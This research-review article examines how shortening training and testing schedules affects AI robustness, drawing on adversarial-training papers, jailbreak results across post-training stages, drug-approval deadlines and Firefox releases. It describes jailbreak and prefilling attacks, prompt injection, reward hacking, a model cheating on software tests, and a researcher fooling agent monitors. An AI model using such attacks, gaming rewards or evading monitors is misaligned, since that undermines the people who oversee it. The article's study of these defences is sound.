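Adversarial training makes attacks part of the training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, state its goal as

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in Δ of loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training photograph, yᵢ its correct label, f_θ the model with weights θ, and δ a change to the photograph. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as changing any pixel's brightness by up to 8 levels on a scale of 255. The inner maximum is the worst error an allowed change can cause. The outer minimum means choosing weights that make this error as small as possible.

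Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a multi-step attack, making a series of small changes to the input and recalculating the slope before each one. Using seven steps makes training about seven times slower. Developers can save time by training for fewer epochs or by using fewer attack steps, but these have very different effects.

Cutting epochs makes a model somewhat less robust if the run is already short. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for 10 epochs, which took 17 minutes, and it correctly classified 45% of attacked images. Training for 40 epochs took 69 minutes and raised that to 51%.

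Training for much longer undoes part of the gain. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, cut the learning rate after 100 epochs and again after 150. Their CIFAR-10 model misclassified 43.2% of attacked test photographs shortly after the first cut and 51.4% by the end of training, although its error on attacked training photographs kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it in all four datasets they tried.

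| Photographs | Lowest error under attack | Error under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The attack on ImageNet was half the size of the others, and the final error there fluctuated by several points from epoch to epoch.

With early stopping, the basic method did about as well as nearly all the newer, more complicated ones. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test data, which slightly inflates the result. The best checkpoint came just after a cut in the learning rate, so a developer who ran out of time at epoch 90 would have missed it. Lowering the rate more gradually didn't prevent robust overfitting, and it made the best checkpoint worse.

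An ordinary accuracy test can miss this loss. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes test photographs that a model classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last, even though it still classified the unaltered versions correctly.

Researchers disagree about the cause. According to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), many believe that the training sets are too small. If so, training longer on the same photographs should make models less robust, while training longer on new ones should help. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) provides evidence for the first prediction. Going from 200 to 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy under attack by 0.64 points. With extra photographs, accuracy still fell by 1.43 points between 400 and 800 epochs.

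Far more data did allow far more training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), researchers trained a large model on 500 million samples, about seven in eight of them computer-generated, and reached 73.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. Such gains take a lot of computing power. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

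### A shortcut with a hidden cost

The other way to save time is to replace the series of small changes with one large change. This single-step training can keep the same number of weight updates, so it compresses the schedule only in a loose sense. But it is the clearest known case where saving training time creates a hidden weakness.

Wong and colleagues tried several versions of it on CIFAR-10, then tested each model with a strong attack that takes 50 small steps from each of ten random starting points.

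| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under the strong attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step from the original photograph | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Single step from a random starting point | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step 25% larger | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step twice as large | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
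| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

The four fast versions took the same time and were about equally accurate on unaltered photographs, but two had no resistance. One possible reason is that a full-size step from the original photograph changes each pixel either by the maximum allowed amount or not at all, so the model learns to resist only those changes and none in between. A random start makes the changes more varied.

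The resistance can disappear within one or two epochs, a failure that Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a copy of a model every 100 batches to study this collapse. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 73% to 80%. The model also became better at resisting the single-step attack used in training.

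A developer who tested models only for accuracy on unaltered photographs and accuracy under the training attack would release the later of Pan's two copies. That copy scores higher on both tests but has a quarter of the earlier one's resistance. A slightly harder test might not help, because the model's accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while its accuracy under the ten-step attack fell sharply.

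A quick check can be enough to catch the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on one small batch of training photographs after each epoch and stopped training when the collapse appeared. This raised the accuracy of the first model in the table under the strong attack from zero to 38.9%, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 71.1%.

Pan also examined why further training doesn't repair the damage. He compared the collapsed weights with a running average of recent weights, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training error by no more than 7.5% but removed 69 to 77% of the resistance. Training pushes the weights back only when a change raises the training error, and this change hardly raised it.

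Other recent work looks at what the model learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model reacts to a planted signal instead of the picture's content. Here the signal is the pattern that the training attack leaves in the picture. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes both the sudden collapse and the slower robust overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible with Pan's, since his is about how the weights move.

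*SORA* (2026) groups the many available remedies by strategy, including random starting points and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack drops by more than 8 points. In his main CIFAR-10 set-up, half the runs without this reset collapsed, and none of the four runs with it did. Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as 53%. In another run, robustness on the test data collapsed while the score that triggers the reset stayed high.

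Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods on the same networks and data. The best single-step methods nearly matched multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, the single-step method LIET reached 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, after 43 minutes of training. Multi-step training reached 50.5% after 117 minutes.

Other fast training methods can produce models whose robustness varies widely from run to run. Pan and Yao trained three models with one such method, ELLE. Under a ten-step attack, the models averaged 51% accuracy and differed by only a few points. Under AutoAttack they averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, which would fit two models at about 47% and one at about 3%. If so, a developer who relied on the ten-step attack could not have told which model was the weak one.

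Success on an easy task doesn't guarantee success on a harder one either. A method called NuAT scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10, almost matching multi-step training. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, it scored 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for multi-step training.

### Fine-tuning and unfamiliar data

Inputs can also differ from the training data without anyone intending harm. Across many image models, accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data quite well. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured how far a model beats that prediction, which they call its effective robustness:

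effective robustness = acc_out − β(acc_in)

Here acc_in is accuracy on familiar data, acc_out is accuracy on unfamiliar data, and β(acc_in) is the acc_out that the general trend predicts. If the trend predicts 70% and the model scores 73%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points.

Researchers fine-tuned pretrained image models and tested them after every epoch. Effective robustness rose at first, peaked partway through and then declined, falling to about zero in several tests. Models trained from scratch never had much of it. Pretraining on larger and more varied datasets raised the peak, so shortening pretraining by using less data might lower it.

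Accuracy on unfamiliar data kept rising until the end of fine-tuning, though more slowly than the trend predicted. A developer who stopped early, when robustness peaked, would get a model that lost less accuracy when the data changed but made more mistakes on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Averaging weights works better than stopping early. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how Wortsman, Ilharco, Kim and colleagues averaged a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised average accuracy on five kinds of unfamiliar images from 68.6% to 77.4% and accuracy on familiar images from 86.2% to 87.1%.

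Language models show some of the same effects. In 2022 Anas Awadalla and colleagues compared more than 350 question-answering models. Relative to their accuracy on familiar questions, models given only instructions or a few examples in the prompt were more accurate on unfamiliar questions than fully fine-tuned models were.

In 2025 Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained a model to navigate streets using compass directions, then tested it with "left" and "right" instead. Further fine-tuning on example answers cut the share of steps it got right on the altered task from about 81% to 1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to about 92%. The kind of training therefore mattered more than the amount. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, also from 2025, attributed much of this weakness in similar tasks to training with fixed instructions, and found that varying the instructions helped.

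### Where a developer can save time

For image models, the effect of a shorter schedule depends on which part the developer cuts.

| What the developer cuts | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|
| Later epochs of ordinary training | Almost none for separately altered photographs; about 7 points lower for fixed patterns |
| Adversarial training, from 40 epochs to 10 | About 6 points lower under attack |
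| Adversarial training after the best checkpoint | About 7 to 23 points higher under attack |
| Attack steps within adversarial training | From almost no loss to a complete loss, depending on the method and the run |
| The last part of fine-tuning | A smaller drop on unfamiliar data, but lower accuracy on it |

Only reducing the number of attack steps regularly produces a severe weakness that ordinary tests miss. The numbers may not apply to chatbots, whose resistance to jailbreaks depends heavily on post-training.

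Single-step training can still be worthwhile if the developer uses some of the saved time for testing. By Pan and Yao's figures, two LIET runs take 87 minutes, half an hour less than one multi-step run. The developer could test both models with AutoAttack and keep the better one. Without a strong test, the developer couldn't reliably tell a good run from a collapsed one.

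## What is lost when post-training is cut short

A chatbot learns to refuse harmful requests mostly in post-training, so cutting it short seems the most likely way for a compressed schedule to weaken the model's resistance to jailbreaks. The evidence clearly supports this for the first stage, which teaches the model to refuse at all. But later stages sometimes make a model easier to jailbreak, and the kind of training often matters more than the amount.

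### The three usual stages

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, including refusals. Preference training comes next and teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. It suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can demonstrate, such as tact. Many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO) for this stage.

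In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and training favours those that score well. For mathematics and code, a program can check whether an answer is right. For other requests, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers of reasoning models rely on reinforcement learning to improve performance on long problems.

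When the Allen Institute post-trained its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning took about two days and reinforcement learning took five. Preference training took 18 hours of computation, but cluster faults spread it over several days. About 86,000 of the 2.25 million prompts for supervised fine-tuning, or just under 4%, came from safety datasets.

A deadline is most likely to shorten reinforcement learning. It comes last, so any earlier delay leaves less time for it, and it has no fixed length. Supervised fine-tuning stops after a set number of passes through the examples (two for Olmo 3), but reinforcement learning can continue as long as scores keep rising. It is also slow, because the model must write long answers before each update. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that during this stage of Olmo 3's training, the chips that update the weights sat idle about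 75% of the time, waiting for answers.

A developer can also save time by experimenting less. Over 91% of the computing power for Olmo 3's post-training went into trying out datasets, reward functions and settings, and the rest went into the final runs. A team in a hurry could therefore cut most of the work without shortening its final runs, and nobody could tell from the number of training steps.

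### Resistance to jailbreaks at each stage

The Allen Institute has published copies of its 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model saved after each stage of post-training. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested those three copies and the untuned model they came from, Meta's Llama 3.1. They used three published attack methods, GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, of which only GCG requires access to the weights.

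The researchers tried to get each model to produce 200 kinds of harmful output listed in the HarmBench benchmark. They allowed up to ten attempts at each and repeated the whole test with ten random seeds. Another language model judged whether an attack had succeeded.

| Version of the model | GCG success | PAIR success | JailBroken success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
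| After preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, provided all of the protection against jailbreaks, and the next two stages removed much of it. If the developer had run out of time after the first stage, it would have released the version that was hardest to jailbreak, though probably not the most useful one.

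The researchers also measured how much computation an attacker needs. To succeed on half of the harmful behaviours, JailBroken needed an average of 9.2 trillion operations per request on the untuned model, 52.4 trillion after supervised fine-tuning and 25.7 trillion after reinforcement learning. The finished model was harder to break than the untuned one, but breaking it took about half as much computation as breaking the supervised fine-tuned version from two stages earlier.

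Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data included too few attacks and that rewarding only correct answers did little to maintain careful refusals, but they didn't test either explanation. The automated judge can make mistakes. None of the attacks adapted to a model's defences, so a determined attacker might do better. The stages also differ in their data and goals, so the results don't show the effect of shortening one.

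The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 shows a similar pattern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of the model, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first, with harmful requests from two benchmarks. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| Stage | SORRY-Bench: direct | SORRY-Bench: reasoning | AILuminate: direct | AILuminate: reasoning |
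|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| After all three stages | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Preference training made both versions less safe, and reinforcement learning then recovered some of the loss on SORRY-Bench. But on the Allen Institute's own safety tests, the reasoning version's average score rose at every stage, from 65.8 to 67.7 to 70.7. So whether the later stages appear to weaken a model depends partly on which tests researchers use.

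Preference training can also protect models against jailbreaks much better than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three untuned models separately with supervised fine-tuning and with ORPO, a form of preference training, then tried 2,000 jailbreak prompts on each resulting model. After supervised fine-tuning, the prompts succeeded 48% of the time on Llama 3.1, 44% on Gemma 2 and 35% on Qwen3. After ORPO, the rates were 22%, 3% and 19%.

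The two methods used different data, though. Supervised fine-tuning used 20,000 prompts, four fifths of them harmless, while preference training used about 11,000 from a safety dataset. The advantage may have come from the method, the data or both, but it didn't come from a larger number of prompts.

### Why safety training can be shallow

When a request is harmful, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, begins its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" about 96% of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, suspected that safety training had changed little beyond those opening words. The chance of a harmful answer is a product:

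P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Training can make harmful answers rare just by making the model less likely to start them. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer 70% of the time and, once it has started, continues 95% of the time. If training cuts the first figure to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, a test of 1,000 harmful requests will turn up about one harmful answer. The model will look safe, but if anything gets it to start a harmful answer, it will still continue 95% of the time.

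Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their untuned versions, token by token, on 330 harmful answers. The models' predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. The researchers then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the start of a harmful answer and let it continue. It produced harmful content 42% of the time when given five tokens and 57% of the time when given 40. Without a supplied opening, it had produced none on the standard version of the test.

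The reverse also worked. The untuned Llama 2 model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%, almost as low as the trained model's.

Haste may not be the cause of this hidden fragility. Qi and colleagues attribute it to the training examples and the training objective. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer, so supervised fine-tuning never covers that situation. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise. If only one answer in 10,000 starts badly, a run with 100,000 answers includes about ten such cases, and doubling its length adds only about ten more. Brief safety training may well be shallow, because the opening words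 are the easiest to change, but longer training of the same kind could be shallow too.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples of a new kind, in which the answer could begin with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before switching to a refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these and included ordinary requests, which kept the model useful.

| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
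|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG attack | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

On a test of general helpfulness, the model's score fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Further training on harmful examples could still undo its safety, but a few hundred well-chosen examples had fixed most of a weakness that remained after Meta's much larger safety effort.

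Other methods also aim to extend safety beyond the first words of an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers ordered the training examples into stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, their models suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models trained with standard DPO. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and commit to a decision before it replies, so that safety no longer depends on the first words of a refusal.

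*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to language models keeping each new word consistent with what came before, which could cause weaknesses beyond the opening of an answer. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow safety comes from selected models and settings and doesn't show that safety is shallow in general.

Cutting the amount of post-training data may also make a model's safety training easier to undo, even if the model passes the same tests on release day. According to *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), models tend to drift back towards their pretraining behaviour when something disturbs them, because the post-training dataset is so much smaller than the pretraining one. The researchers found this effect in many experiments but, because of the cost, did not check it across a complete course of pretraining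 and post-training.

### Too much training on a flawed score

Reinforcement learning can also go on too long. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained against it for long enough learns to exploit its mistakes. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the score from the large one. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results:

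true score = d × (α − β log d)

The variable d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the true score is 1.00 at d = 1, peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, then falls to 0.98 at d = 5 and to zero at about 7.4. The score from the imitation can keep rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score has no warning that the true score is falling.

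Models trained with DPO, which has no separate reward model, decline in a similar way when they move too far from their starting point, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). When training uses a reward model, developers can slow the decline by retraining it on new human feedback, though each round helps less than the last.

Post-training can start to harm a model early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained for 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of the run, its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training, and its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Stopping this run early would have limited the harm.

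*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that answered questions by searching for information. In training, it earned points for searching often and citing sources, whether or not its answer was right. Its training score rose while its accuracy on new questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward caused this drop, and allowing longer answers didn't fix it.

How long training remains useful depends on how good the scoring is. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports on long training runs in health and finance. Models graded by a first draft of the scoring rules peaked early and then got rapidly worse, while those graded by repeatedly improved rules kept their gains for much longer. A developer that rushes the scoring rules but keeps the long run could therefore end up with a worse model than one that shortens both. These experiments measured accuracy and answer quality, so they are only indirect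 evidence about jailbreaks.

### Method, data and time

Safety training works best against attacks like those it includes. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given additional reinforcement learning for safety on attacks written in ordinary language. The additional training lowered the success rate of the PAIR attack from 98% to 75% and of JailBroken from 86% to 83%. But it raised the success rate of GCG, which produces strings of text that look nothing like ordinary language, from 36% to 67%.

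Methods also differ in how much they achieve in the same time. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the paper's own method, training with each for 30 minutes on a single chip. The paper's method left the fewest successful attacks on both models and both benchmarks tested, even though it takes longer to complete a full pass through the data. A team with little time might gain more by changing its method than by training for another half hour.

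GPT-6 Astra is the most prominent case of a developer crediting better methods for a gain in robustness. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the improvement to new training techniques for robustness.

Some of OpenAI's comparisons are biased towards the newer model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one set of fixed tests for which OpenAI had automated attackers write prompts to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which limited any advantage Astra could gain from having trained against the same attackers. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjust their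 approach during a conversation, and OpenAI had kept those attackers out of training too.

Prompt injection tests by an outside company, Gray Swan, show a similar pattern. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Over 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trains its models to resist such instructions by exposing them to an automated attacker, much as researchers train image classifiers on altered photographs.

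Astra is good evidence that a developer can make a newer model harder to jailbreak, but it can't show whether method matters more than time, because OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. Astra and the older model also differ in pretraining, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

### Changing only the length of post-training

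The closest thing to a direct test of the effect of training time is the reinforcement learning run that the Allen Institute continued after releasing Olmo 3. The run had reached 750 steps when the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was first released and 2,300 by Olmo 3.1, and the extra steps were more passes through the same data. Ettinger and colleagues report the scores of both versions.

| Test | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
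|---|---|---|
| Safety (average) | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| General chat (AlpacaEval) | 74.2 | 69.1 |

This is the best evidence that cutting post-training short can make a model less safe. The safety score rose by almost 15 points during the extra training, compared with only four points between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the first release. Someone who looked only at the MATH and programming scores would have thought the extra training pointless. The Allen Institute could see the weakness, though, because its own safety tests measured it. The team stopped at 2,300 steps for lack of computing power and thought a longer run might help further.

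This result comes from one run of one model, and an average safety score doesn't show how much harder the model became to jailbreak. Reinforcement learning made Tülu 3 easier to jailbreak, so the safety gain may depend on which tests are used or on what the training rewards.

No published study appears to have varied only the time given to post-training and then measured robustness. Researchers could do this by running every post-training stage at a quarter, half and full length, using the same pretrained model and data, with several random seeds for each length. Each run would need its own learning-rate decay. The researchers would then attack the finished models with methods not used in training.

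That experiment would still not account for developers saving time by trying fewer recipes. To study that, researchers could give several teams the same model and computing power but different deadlines, and let each team decide what to cut.

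## What a shorter test period fails to find

A developer can also shorten testing without changing training. This doesn't change the model, but the developer learns less about it. How much less depends on how rare the model's faults are and whether finding them takes more trials or more time.

### How many trials it takes to find a rare fault

Suppose a fault appears once in every N trials on average, and the trials are independent of one another. A single trial misses the fault with probability 1 − 1/N, so the chance that n trials all miss it is

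P(missed) = (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 trials, testers who run 1,000 trials have about a 10% chance of finding it. Running 10,000 trials raises the chance to only 63%, and testers need about 30,000 to reach 95%.

Suppose testers run 2,500 trials a week and the developer cuts the test period from twelve weeks to three. The table shows the chance that the testers find a fault.

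| How often the fault appears | 3 weeks (7,500 trials) | 12 weeks (30,000 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 53% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7% | 26% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.7% | 3% |

Shortening a test period matters most for faults that are neither common nor extremely rare. A short test still finds the common ones, and even a long test will probably miss the rarest. A fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations would occur about a thousand times a day in a chatbot that handles ten million conversations daily.

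Testers can use the same formula to put an upper limit on the failure rate when they find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about one failure in 10,000 after 30,000 trials without a failure, but a shorter test of 7,500 trials raises it to about one in 2,500, which is four times as high.

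Real tests often fall short of these figures because their trials are not independent. If testers reword 300 prompts in 100 ways each, the resulting 30,000 trials may find little more than 300 independent trials would. The trials also have to resemble real use, since no number of English prompts will reveal a fault that appears only in Welsh. If the person or program grading the answers misses half the failures, testers need twice as many trials.

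### What time buys that more machines can't

The formula counts trials rather than days, and twelve machines can run as many trials in a week as one machine runs in twelve weeks. AI systems already write attack prompts and grade the answers, so thirty thousand automated trials might take an afternoon. A developer can therefore argue that automation makes long test periods unnecessary. This is a good argument for faults that a program can both provoke and recognise.

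Designing new tests is harder to speed up than running existing ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has a set of 228 tasks for measuring how well models work on their own. Only five of them are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Running those five a thousand times would give a very precise score on them, but somebody would have to design more long tasks to learn how a model handles long work in general.

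People also find weaknesses by studying how a particular system works. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A larger team could have divided up the work, but each member would still have needed time to learn the system. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so a current model would find it very hard to do the same.

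Some faults take time to appear, however many trials run at once. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites an estimate that half of all new black-box warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, came more than seven years after a drug's introduction. Doubling the number of patients in a six-month trial can't reveal a harm that begins in the second year. A model's weights don't age as a body does, so the nearest equivalents in AI are probably faults in tasks that last for weeks and effects on people who use a chatbot for months.

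Developers also need time to fix the faults that testers find. They have to work out the cause, change the model and test it again, because tests the old version passed are weak evidence about the new one. They can rerun automated tests quickly, but diagnosis and retraining may take much longer. If testers find a serious fault two days before a launch, the developer may have to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a model it knows is faulty.

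### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The evidence on hurried checking is better in medicine. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines of six months for reviewing the most important new drugs and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

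Companies finish their main clinical trials before they apply for approval, so the deadlines gave the FDA less time to examine the evidence but didn't directly shorten the trials.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved shortly before one of these deadlines later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if it led to a new black-box warning or withdrawal from the market.

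The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

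The FDA's own published counts of safety problems up to the end of 2007, for the same numbers of drugs, show smaller differences. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two groups had the same risk.

| Safety problem | 88 deadline approvals | 226 other approvals | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) | 0.19 |
| New black-box warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) | 0.395 |

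Neither difference is statistically significant, but the numbers are too small to rule out a large effect. A few drugs could also change the results. If two of the five withdrawals among the deadline approvals had instead been in the other group, the withdrawal rates would have been nearly equal, at 3.4% and 3.5%.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They first confirmed that the deadlines had changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. Among drugs with a six-month deadline that were still awaiting approval, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

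The researchers then looked at safety problems in 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. These estimates are very imprecise, as the published standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The FDA's raw counts give a ratio of only 2.2 for withdrawals, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which drugs researchers include and how they adjust for differences between them.

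Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this result in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis had left out obvious alternative causes. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had answered the 2008 study on the agency's behalf, so this was not an independent check.

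Even a reliable link would not prove that haste caused the harm, because the FDA did not choose at random which drugs to approve just before a deadline. Reviewers may spend longer on drugs that worry them. Those drugs would then tend to be undecided as the deadline approached, and they might have more safety problems later however carefully the FDA had reviewed them. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing otherwise similar drugs, but they could not match drugs on reviewers' private doubts because they had no data on them.

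Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the final stage of a drug review suffers most under a deadline. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about rushing to finish drug labels and having too little time to consult outside advisers. The researchers also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. If their explanation is right, some of the harm came from poor warnings about how to use a drug, and the FDA might have improved those warnings without another trial.

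Accelerated approval is a closer parallel to testing an AI model for less time, because the FDA approves these drugs on less evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* explains that the approvals rest on indirect signs of benefit, which companies must confirm afterwards with direct evidence. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a finding that such drugs are 3.5 times as likely to receive a black-box warning later. But these drugs treat serious or life-threatening conditions, so they may well be riskier to begin with.

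### Firefox's rapid releases

Mozilla used to release a major version of its Firefox web browser about once a year. In 2011 it switched to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. Mozilla argued that small, frequent releases would improve quality and bring users new features sooner.

*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions released before and after the switch and found no significant difference in crashes per day or crash-related bugs reported per day. The median time to fix a bug fell from 16 days to six. However, developers fixed a smaller share of the bugs, and the new versions tended to crash sooner after the user started them.

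Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2015) asked Mozilla staff about these results in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, and two engineers replied. One thought Firefox crashed sooner, after about six minutes instead of eleven, probably because of large changes to the browser that happened to coincide with the switch. The other suspected the cause was trouble combining code from separate teams.

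One of the engineers also said that harder bugs were now being pushed to later releases. That makes the six-day figure less impressive, because the researchers measured repair times only for bugs that developers had fixed. If developers leave the hardest bugs unfixed, the median repair time falls even when nobody works faster.

Mozilla tested each new version for about 18 weeks in three channels, with roughly 100,000 users in the first, a million in the second and ten million in the third. It could still release a version every six weeks because several versions moved through the channels at once. Its release schedule is therefore quite different from that of an AI developer that reduces testing from months to days.

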